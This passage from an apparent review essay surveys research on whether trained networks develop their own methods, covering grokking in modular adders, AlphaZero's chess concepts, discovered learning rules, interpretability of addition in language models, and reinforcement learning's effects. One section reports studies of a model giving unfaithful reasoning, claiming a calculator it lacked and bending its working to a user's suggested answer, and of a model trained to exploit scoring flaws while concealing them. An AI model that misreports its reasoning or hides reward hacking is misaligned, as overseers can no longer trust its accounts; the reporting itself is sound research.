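They attribute the change largely to *weight decay*, a common addition to the learning rule that shrinks every weight a little at each update. Memorised answers and rotation both fit the training questions, but rotation uses smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), later researchers described grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising part of the network. Their account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising.

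Weight decay is probably not the whole explanation. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without it or some similar restraint, but Power and colleagues' main example did, after far more updates. Power and colleagues suspect that random noise in training also helps, though neither noise nor weight decay provides a network with any trigonometry.

### A second algorithm for the same sums

Networks trained on the same task can learn different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some of the networks used the rotation procedure, which the paper calls the Clock algorithm, and others used a procedure that nobody had described before, the Pizza algorithm.

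A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint between 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 7.5, and the midpoint between 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, at 1.5, so one straight line through the centre passes through both. Both pairs add up to 3 on the clock, and the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 3 is also on that line. Each possible answer has its own line, and the network finds the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

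The procedure fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The pairs 3 and 9, and 2 and 8, both have their midpoint in the centre, although one pair adds up to 12 and the other to 10. All the lines meet there, so the midpoint can't be used to tell the answers apart. Networks get round this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair on opposite sides of one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 33%, compared with 91% with three circles.

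The weak spot also gave the researchers a way to recognise the algorithm. A Pizza network's scores have the form

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

in which the first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. The network's confidence therefore depends on how far apart the two numbers are, which is not the case in a Clock network. For single circles in one of their networks, Zhong and colleagues found that this formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

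The algorithm a network learned depended largely on *attention*, the part of a transformer that uses the content of the input to decide how to combine information from different positions. The Clock algorithm multiplies values from the two inputs, which attention makes easy. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which the network's other layers can easily calculate. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from none to the normal amount and found a fairly sharp boundary between Pizza and Clock networks. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock algorithm. All the networks they compared answered every test question correctly, so accuracy could not show which algorithm a network used.

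By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two, three or four layers did. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of those procedures for later. Most of the networks in the experiment used procedures that nobody had explained, even though the task was very simple.

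Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Grokking*, repeated the experiment with a 48-layer transformer. When it learned arithmetic modulo 97, it again arranged the numbers in a ring. Bypassing the attention in the middle third of the network barely affected accuracy, but bypassing it in the early or late layers made accuracy collapse. The researchers argue that grokking is therefore "scalable to large language models". Their network had the depth of a language model, but its vocabulary was only 97 numbers and two other symbols. The result shows that a large network can learn a compact solution when trained on a single task, but it does not show what happens when a network is trained on thousands of tasks.

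### How the modular adders meet the four conditions

The modular adders clearly meet the condition of origin. Their designers influenced which algorithm emerged by choosing how much attention the network had, but they specified neither the Clock nor the Pizza algorithm. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* that even when people set a network's starting weights to carry out a known algorithm, the network can lose any clear relation to it during ordinary training.

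The case for novelty is just as good, because the training data contained symbols and correct answers, with no trigonometry to copy. The trigonometric identities used in the Clock algorithm are centuries old, so in Boden's terms the algorithm was new to the network but not historically new. The Pizza algorithm may be new in both senses, although it is a modest addition to mathematics.

The adders only partly meet the condition of generality. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined filled in the 70% of the table left out of its training, which rules out memorising. But it has no symbol for any number above 112, so its method covers only a very small class of problems. A person who understands clock addition can switch to a modulus of 114 straight away, while the network would need new symbols and more training. The adders do not meet the condition of control, because they cannot describe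 their procedure or exchange it for another.

### Chess concepts that AlphaZero did not get from people

Mathematicians already understand modular addition well, so a network that learns it is unlikely to teach them much. Chess is more promising, because AlphaZero became stronger than any human player without seeing human games and may have learned things people don't know. It also rediscovered a lot that they already knew. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2021 study by McGrath and others, in which AlphaZero acquired many human chess concepts between training steps 10,000 and 30,000 and reinvented human opening theory by step 60,000.

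In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people didn't already know. When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, with positions that show the concept lying further along it than positions that don't. For a familiar concept such as king safety, people could supply examples of both kinds and calculate the direction that separates them.

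No one can supply examples of an unknown concept, so Schut and colleagues took their examples from AlphaZero's search. They compared the network's internal states along a line of play that the search chose with those along inferior lines. They then used convex optimisation (a standard technique for finding the best solution to a well-behaved problem) to find a simple direction that separated the two sets of states. Such a direction captures something about why AlphaZero chose the line it did.

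Many directions found in this way would be useless to a human player, so the researchers applied two filters. To check that a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know it and trained that version on example positions. They kept the concept only if the earlier version then chose the same moves as the finished AlphaZero in other positions where the concept applied. To check that a concept was new, they collected the network's internal states for positions from human games and from AlphaZero's games. They kept the concept if they could reconstruct it better from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games.

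Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the selected concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried to solve new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. This suggests that the players, who had already spent most of their lives studying chess, learned something they could apply beyond the examples.

The test used only four players and a limited number of positions, so the size of the improvement is much less certain than its direction. Some of the improvement may have come from the players getting used to AlphaZero's style or to this kind of puzzle. The test also did not measure whether the players won more games afterwards.

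*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025. Its significance statement, which New Savanna's *Humans learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero* (2025) reproduces, describes the concepts as "machine-unique knowledge", a stronger claim than the novelty filter can support. The filter compares patterns in two collections of games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. It can identify ideas that are rare in human play, but a player may have considered such an idea and rejected it, or used it in a game outside the collection. The grandmasters could also learn from the examples, so the ideas were evidently not beyond human understanding.

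The chess concepts are at least as strong a case as modular addition on origin and novelty. No person specified them, AlphaZero had no human games to copy, and they may be historically new. They are also more general than a single surprising move such as AlphaGo's move 37, because each concept applies to many positions and the researchers tested it on new ones. However, all the positions were from chess, and a concept that suggests promising plans without guaranteeing the right move is a heuristic, not a method. AlphaZero also has little control over its concepts, since it uses them to choose moves but cannot explain them. The researchers had to extract the concepts, and the grandmasters had to work out their meaning from examples.

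### A learning rule that people did not write

In all of these cases, people wrote the learning rule that changed the network's weights. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to find a rule for reinforcement learning automatically. Many rules designed by people use a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward is still to come, and improve it by *bootstrapping*, which means using a later estimate to correct an earlier one. Suppose a game-playing program expects to win 5 more points, then makes a move, gains 1 point and now expects 6 more. Its earlier estimate should have been about 7, so the learning rule raises it toward 7.

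Oh and colleagues built a system that had to discover both what an agent should predict and how the agent should learn from its predictions. It found its own alternative to value functions and a form of bootstrapping, though neither idea had been built in. The search used only toy environments, but agents that learned by the resulting rule played Atari video games reasonably well.

In 2025 Oh and co-authors described DiscoRL, a much more powerful successor, in *Nature*. The discovery process has two levels. At the lower level, many agents play games and change their weights according to the current rule. The rule is a neural network that takes in an agent's experience and produces targets for the agent's predictions. At the upper level, an optimisation procedure changes the weights of the rule so that agents trained with it earn more reward.

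According to *GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same procedure on a much smaller scale, each of the original DiscoRL agents trained for 20 million to 200 million steps before a new one replaced it. One version of the rule, Disco57, needed about 34 billion steps across 57 Atari games to reach its best form.

People still chose the games, the design of the agents, the information the learning rule would receive and the kind of output it would produce. They also wrote the upper-level procedure that improved the rule, but they did not write the calculation that turns an agent's experience into targets. In terms of Turing's comparison, the learning rule is no longer part of the constitution, because a higher fixed procedure can change it.

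A version of the rule called Disco103 matched or surpassed human-designed rules on Atari games, on Procgen (a set of games whose levels a program generates) and on the survival game Crafter, according to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026). The Atari scores are weak evidence of generality, because the search for the rule also used Atari games. The 2020 work's step from toy environments to Atari is a fairer test, though the scores were less impressive. All of these environments have only one learner, and the 2026 paper leaves open how such a rule performs when an agent must cooperate with a teammate that is also learning.

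Discovered learning rules meet the condition of origin, though people supplied more of the framework than they did for the modular adders. They also meet the condition of novelty, because the search rewarded rules for their results and gave them no existing algorithm to imitate. They are in one respect the most general of these cases, because a learning rule can train new agents on tasks that had no part in its discovery, while a modular adder can only add. But a learning rule cannot control its own method or explain why it sets a particular target. People decide where to apply it, and they typically evaluate it by freezing its weights and training new agents with it.

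### From single tasks to general systems

The modular adders are a counterexample to the claim that a trained network can only copy its data or follow steps that people wrote. Several features of these experiments make it hard to infer how often general systems find methods of their own.

The networks trained only on modular addition had no description of their method to copy. A language model, however, was probably trained on trigonometry textbooks and many explanations of clock arithmetic, so finding the Clock algorithm inside it would not show that it developed the method independently.

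A network that only adds modulo 113 could hardly have shown control, because it never has to select a method to suit the problem. Its failure on this condition is therefore weak evidence about systems that handle many kinds of problems.

This kind of analysis is also hard to scale up. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyse one small network on one task, and they note that larger models use more circuits (groups of connected components that carry out a computation), and larger ones. Their measures of progress apply only to this kind of arithmetic. They could also check the network's answers against a complete table of correct ones, and no such table exists for most of what people ask of a language model.

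Some researchers hope that different networks develop similar circuits, so that findings from one will carry over to others. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, call this idea the universality hypothesis and say that, if it is true, knowledge may transfer from toy models to the largest ones. The evidence from modular addition is mixed. Rings of numbers turned up in both one-layer and 48-layer networks, but changing the strength of attention was enough to produce a different algorithm, and most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained did not form clear rings. Researchers who want to know how a language model does arithmetic therefore have to examine the language model itself.

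## Methods found inside language models

Three research teams have examined the inside of language models to see how they add two numbers, which the models learned to do as a by-product of predicting text. One team found a rotation procedure, another found a collection of narrow rules, and the third found two calculations that run side by side. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may add differently.

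Kowalska and Kwaśnicka separate studies that only observe a network from those that change something inside it and watch the effect. Observation alone is especially risky in a language model because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. All three teams therefore intervened, as Nanda and colleagues did with their modular adder. The main technique in two of the studies is *activation patching*. Researchers run the model on 36 + 59 and record its internal state at one point in the network. They then run it on 21 + 59, replace the state at that point with the recorded one, and check whether the answer shifts from 80 towards 95. If it does, the model uses something in that state to work out the sum.

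### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models, each with 6 to 8 billion weights, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. Most of their detailed analysis concerns GPT-J, whose simpler design makes its neurons easier to interpret.

The models' internal state for a number a has one part that grows steadily with a, and others that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe it by the formula

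helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

where C is a table of coefficients that they fitted to the model. A point that circles while moving steadily forward traces a helix, hence the name. Each circle works like one of the clock hands in the modular adders. For 36 + 59 the positions are:

| Numbers per full turn | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
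|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0, after a full turn |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5, after a full turn |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The smaller circles again separate the right answer, 95, from its neighbours, 94 and 96. Since 195 has the same position as 95 on all four circles, only the steadily growing part can separate them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested a simpler way to add, using a plain number line. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's states for the numbers 0 to 99. The line fit very closely (R² = 0.997), but adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself was right over 80% of the time. Small errors in position matter much more on the line than on the circles.

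To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers patched in the helix's nine-part reconstruction of a state instead of the recorded state. At the best layer, the reconstruction raised the right answer's score by 7.21, about 86% of the 8.34 increase from the real state. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical summary, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by only 3.09. Deleting the helix from the state harmed addition about as much as deleting the whole state. Further patching showed roughly which layers perform each step. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, brings the two helices together, layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

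Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that layers 14 to 18 combine the helices using trigonometric identities, as in the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate this calculation, which is the most important step. Their evidence for the Clock algorithm therefore comes from what goes into those layers and what comes out. The evidence is weaker for Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, which may use additional algorithms. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the statistical summary even in GPT-J, so it probably does not capture everything the model represents about numbers.

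More than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. The fault seems to lie in the final conversion, where the scores of the candidate answers rise and fall with a period of 10. When the correct answer is 95, for example, 85 and 105 have the closest scores. Forgotten carries don't seem to explain the errors, because answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits called for a carry.

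### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They also examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but focused on Llama3-8B, and they covered subtraction, multiplication and division as well. Using patching, they found a circuit that accounts for 96% of the model's performance on problems it answers correctly. Within that circuit, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough for any one operation.

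Many of these neurons respond to patterns that a person can recognise. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another kind responds when the first number is even. No single neuron determines the answer, but many of them each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to one or more types of heuristic.

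The 96% figure shows where in the model the arithmetic happens but not how it works, because a circuit in the same place could run any procedure. Switching neurons off gives better evidence. When the researchers disabled one type of heuristic, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that matched its pattern, and generally by less on other problems. They could also use the numbers in a problem to predict which neurons the model would rely on to solve it. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

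The 91% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers drew up the list of heuristics by looking at neurons, and counted a neuron as a match if the problems that activated it overlapped sufficiently with those the heuristic predicted. They acknowledge that the categories reflect what people find recognisable. Their account of the errors is also incomplete. On average, problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the right answer.

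In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from many stages of training, the heuristics developed gradually and accounted for most of the arithmetic from early on. In the modular adders, by contrast, grokking involved a general procedure replacing memorised answers. However, the comparison across Pythia's stages starts at training step 23,000, the earliest available stage with good arithmetic, so it gives little evidence about earlier training.

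### Rough size and last digit

In the third study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that the company released in October 2024. They replaced part of the model with a more readable substitute, which they trained and which is made up of 30 million *features*. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas or a number ending in 9. They used the substitute to trace which features influenced one another on a particular prompt, then tested the result by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

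Researchers found two paths in the model's calculation of 36 + 59. One estimates the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds only the last digit. A feature for 6 plus 9 activates one for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. The model has memorised the addition table for single digits, as a schoolchild does, but the traced calculation contains no carrying.

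The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that doesn't explicitly state a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, because the year equals the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year became 1998. It is also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement starts at minute 6 and the earlier ones lasted about 39 minutes. A rule memorised only for prompts such as "36+59=" would not work in either case.

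Lindsey and colleagues do not quantify how much of the model's addition the two paths explain. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, published the successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. Their tool does not explain why the model attends to particular tokens, and they don't know how the model detects that a citation calls for addition.

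### Whether the accounts conflict

The choice of models explains some of the disagreement. Two of the studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but the evidence for the helix account is strongest in GPT-J, while the heuristics account is based mainly on a Llama model. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that the Llama neurons in the earlier study have patterns they did not see in GPT-J.

Much of the rest comes from looking at the same thing at different scales. A neuron that reads the circle with two positions responds to even numbers, and Nikankin and colleagues would list it as a heuristic. A neuron that reads the circle with ten positions responds to a last digit, and the exact path in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be built from such neurons. The estimating path needs only the largest circle and the steadily growing part. A rotation procedure may therefore look like a bag of heuristics to someone who examines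 it one neuron at a time. Nobody has shown this in full for any of the models, and Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only one part of a more complex mechanism.

Researchers disagree mainly about what to call these procedures. Kantamneni and Tegmark write of "complex mathematical algorithms", while Nikankin and colleagues deny that the models use a robust algorithm at all. Relying on memorised rules doesn't rule out having a method, because the school routine for addition also relies on a memorised table. The school routine counts as a method because it works for any two numbers, and the models' procedures don't meet that standard. GPT-J gets almost one in five two-digit sums wrong, and all three models in the helix study do worse with larger numbers. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. However, a system that can apply the same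 addition to a citation and a table of observations has more than a trick for one kind of question. "An imperfect method with a limited range" seems a fairer description than either of the two in the papers.

### When the model explains its own addition

The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is how people learn to add at school, but the traced calculation was the same as before, with an estimate and a last digit. The last digit does depend on 6 plus 9, as the reply suggests, but the researchers could not find the carrying step.

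Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add because training strengthened whatever connections produced correct answers, so its explanation need not match its method. Claude 3.5 Haiku's training text certainly included the school routine, since the model can recite it, but the model uses a different method when it adds without writing out the steps. This is only suggestive evidence that the method is novel, because the training text may also have described estimating and checking the last digit.

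The result is bad news for control, because the description was fluent and plausible but wrong about the central step. A user who relied on it would expect errors from forgotten carries, not from an inaccurate estimate. Still, this is one sum in one model, and the trace misses a great deal, so it could have missed some carrying too.

The reasoning a model writes out before it answers does not always match how it reaches the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given three problems, and its written steps looked like genuine work in all of them, but tracing its computation confirmed them only in the first. There it had to find the square root of 0.64, and it did work from the square root of 64. In the second it had to find the cosine of 23423, which it cannot calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. In the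 third, a version of the cosine problem, the user said that the final answer should be 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model gave the cosine as 0.8, the value that would lead to 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to fit it, whereas in the square-root problem the model kept to the correct value.

Training can also widen the gap. The study includes a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. The training also penalised any mention of the flaws, so the model did not disclose them when asked. Lindsey and colleagues still found that a feature representing the flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tested.

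There is some evidence that models have usable information about themselves. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default and which familiar names switch off. By manipulating these features, researchers could make the model act as if it knew something it didn't, or didn't know something it did. This evidence concerns what the model knows, not how it calculates. The mechanism is also imperfect, and in one case a familiar name led the model to invent a paper by that author. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that more advanced models will have more sophisticated circuits of this kind. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparison of trace and explanation on those models, over many problems instead of one.

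### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model, which produces one token at a time, to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

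The researchers altered these features to test whether their early activity affects what the model writes. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. When they inserted "green" at the line break, it wrote lines that led naturally to "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the inserted word ended the line 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the intervention had an effect only at the line break.

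The "rabbit" features also influenced the choice of "like" in the middle of the line, because a comparison is a convenient way to reach the word "rabbit". The model had already selected an ending and chose words that would lead to it. It did much the same with the cosine, working back from 4 to 0.8. This made the calculation dishonest, even though the same procedure improves a couplet.

Planning of this kind clearly meets the condition of origin, since nobody told the model to choose the rhyme first and planning is not part of the training objective. It also shows a small part of what control requires, because the model represents two possible endings and chooses one. Novelty is harder to judge. Finished poems do not show the order in which poets thought of the words, but the training text may well have included advice on writing verse. The model does not always seem to plan, as the researchers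 found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. Their blog post, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that models "learn their own strategies to solve problems". This is accurate for the rhymes if "own" means that no person wrote the strategy.

### Good orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model that predicts something well has also learned what explains it. They used planetary orbits, which Johannes Kepler accurately described as ellipses in the seventeenth century. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force, F = G·m₁m₂/r², which depends on the two masses and the distance between them and applies to much more than orbits. The researchers tested whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's law.

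Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its data were coordinates rather than text, so it was not a language model, but it was trained in the same way as one is pretrained. It predicted positions in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

Their test, the *inductive bias probe*, looks at how a model generalises from a few examples of a new task. A simpler case shows the idea. A marker moves along a row of five squares, starting at the first. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both leave it on the second square. The researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, train the model briefly on a few labelled sequences and have it label the rest. It cannot know the label of a square it has had no examples for. But if it keeps track of the square, it should give two sequences the same label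 whenever they end in the same place. The test therefore measures consistency instead of accuracy, with two scores:

R-IB = E[ 1(m(x) = m(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m(x) = m(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

Here m(x) is the model's answer for sequence x, φ(x) is the true state (in this case, the square), 1(…) is 1 when two answers agree and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over many pairs and many random labellings. The first score is high if the model gives the same answer for sequences with the same state, and the second is high if it gives different answers for sequences with different states. A model that always answers 0 would score perfectly on the first and fail the second.

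On the five squares, the transformer's first choice of next move was always legal, but its two scores were only 0.48 and 0.68, where 1 is perfect. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In the board game Othello, where the state is the whole board, a transformer trained on 20 million games got 0.70 on the first score, compared with 0.71 for a transformer without that training. About 90% of the trained transformer's preferred moves were still legal.

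For the planets, the state is their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A version of the probe for continuous quantities showed that the orbit model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. The researchers then trained it further to predict forces, but its predictions for our own solar system were poor. They also ran symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits, on its predictions for five samples of other solar systems and got a different formula each time, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). When they gave the true states to a comparison model, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

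The strange formulas show only that the predictions follow no simple law of mass and distance. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, so a cosine of a cosine in the result doesn't mean the network contains one. The test may also have been somewhat unfair, because light and heavy planets follow nearly the same path around a much heavier sun, so an orbit reveals little about the planet's mass. But it does reveal the distance, which three of the five formulas leave out.

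Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason in Othello. When they trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. It had kept only the information needed to predict the next move. An orbit model can likewise continue a curve without representing forces. The researchers also cite a 2023 study by Lemos and others, in which a different kind of network did recover the law of gravitation from orbital data, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines the transformer's failure and describes the cause as still unclear.

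If that explanation is right, how widely a learned procedure applies depends on how many different tasks it was needed for in training. Predicting text can require addition in sums, citations, price lists and timetables, and a model that can reuse one procedure for all of them has an advantage. With the orbit data, the only task was to predict the next position.

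## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

Developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to train language models, especially in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. This training raises test scores considerably, but researchers disagree about why. Some believe the rewards teach a model new methods, which would be *acquisition*. Others believe they only make the model use its existing abilities more often, which is a form of *elicitation*.

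A language model begins reinforcement learning after training on a vast amount of text, including many worked solutions, so its first attempts are already far from random. AlphaZero, by contrast, started from random play, which makes it seem natural to think of reinforcement learning as a way of acquiring new abilities.

The dispute affects whether a model's method meets the condition of novelty. A method learned from rewards alone is very unlikely to be a copy, but if the rewards only brought out a method the model already had, that method may have come from a textbook in the pretraining data.

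How the training works gives the elicitation view some initial support. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model attempts the same problem several times, a program scores each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and training compares each score with the group's average. If 2 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.125. The correct attempts score well above that and become more likely, while the others become slightly less likely. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Used this way, the algorithm can only strengthen what the model already produces occasionally.

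### Counting many attempts

To tell the two views apart, researchers need to know what the base model could do before the extra training, and one attempt per problem reveals too little. They therefore use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a correct solution appears in 2% of a base model's attempts, the model will almost certainly seem unable to solve the problem after one attempt. The chance of at least one correct solution rises to 28% with 16 attempts, 73% with 64, and 99.4% with 256.

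Which of two models scores higher can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 2% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solves one in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the RL model scores 45% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts, the base model scores 99.4% and the RL model 50%. In this example, training makes the model far more useful but reduces the range of problems it can solve.

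*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The RL models did better with few attempts, but on every mathematics benchmark the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. One RL model began nearly 30 points ahead of its base model but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

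The base models were already fairly likely to write the solutions that the RL models wrote. By contrast, *distillation*, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, did enable a model to solve more problems. This shows that pass@k can detect an expansion in the range of problems a model can solve.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the catching up. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who made 256 random guesses per problem would hit the right answer on about 23% of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had written at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and for 5 of 6 in the AIME, leaving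 out an ambiguous case. Guessing explains little of the GSM8K result, but six problems are too few to rule it out for the AIME. The researchers also tested programming, where a wrong program rarely passes all its tests by luck.

### Better answers without training

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's likely solutions more likely, a different way of sampling from the base model should produce the same improvement. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaling, so an answer that was twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely.

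Lowering the *temperature*, a standard setting, makes a model favour its likelier next tokens. This differs from raising the probabilities of complete answers to the fourth power. Suppose a model gives a 40% probability to one solution that starts with opening A, and 30% to each of two solutions that start with opening B. At a low temperature, the model is more likely to choose B, because B's solutions total 60%. Raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power favours A, because its one solution is likelier than either of B's.

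Nobody can calculate the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du used an approximation. The model writes a passage, goes back to a random point and rewrites the rest. It then keeps or discards the new version by a rule based on how likely each version is. This uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but it needs no training and no program to check the answers.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with plain sampling, 74.8% with the new sampling method and 78.5% after reinforcement learning. Lowering the temperature alone raised the base model's score to 69.0%, about two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning. On programming problems, the new method scored higher than the RL model, 57.3% to 53.7%, but the RL model had trained only on mathematics. The new method's largest lead in programming was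 with another model, Phi-3.5-mini, but reinforcement learning had widened that lead by lowering the model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

Some of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from learning the required answer format, not from better reasoning. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on problems where it earned a reward only if it put the right number inside a prescribed wrapper. After brief training, its score under this rule rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. When the researchers counted correct answers with or without the wrapper, the score rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. In one example, the model got the correct answer, 7, both before and after training, but put it in the wrapper only after training.

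Du and colleagues also identified internal features that reinforcement learning had strengthened, mostly related to layout, and added them to the base model while it was answering. This raised its score under the wrapper rule to 19.2% without changing its weights. However, much longer training also raised the score without that rule, from 30.0% to 40.8%. The model first learned to present its answers, then improved by a smaller amount in mathematics.

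For another small model, the researchers selected 29 GSM8K problems that the RL model solved but the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token. The base model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts. This is weaker evidence for elicitation than it seems, because the base model could already solve most of these problems fairly often, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt.

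In another of their comparisons, putting a few worked examples in the prompt helped a base model almost as much as reinforcement learning did on easier problems, but much less on harder ones. With the examples, its score on GSM8K rose from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% after reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500 problems, its score rose from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after reinforcement learning.

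### A few hundred decisions

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked at harder problems still, and measured how much of the improvement each explanation could account for. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, and tested it on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy per attempt from 10.00% to 19.32%. The researchers then modified the base model's output in different ways, and calculated the share of this gain that each modification recovered:

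recovery = (accuracy with the modification − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00)

In the most informative test, both models receive the same unfinished answer at every step. The base model supplies the next token unless the RL model ranks a different token highest, which happened at about 4% of positions. At those positions, the RL model's token is used instead.

| What the researchers did | Accuracy per attempt | Share of the gain recovered |
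|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00% | – |
| Sharpened sampling at selected positions | 9.84% | None |
| Forced the opening word "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
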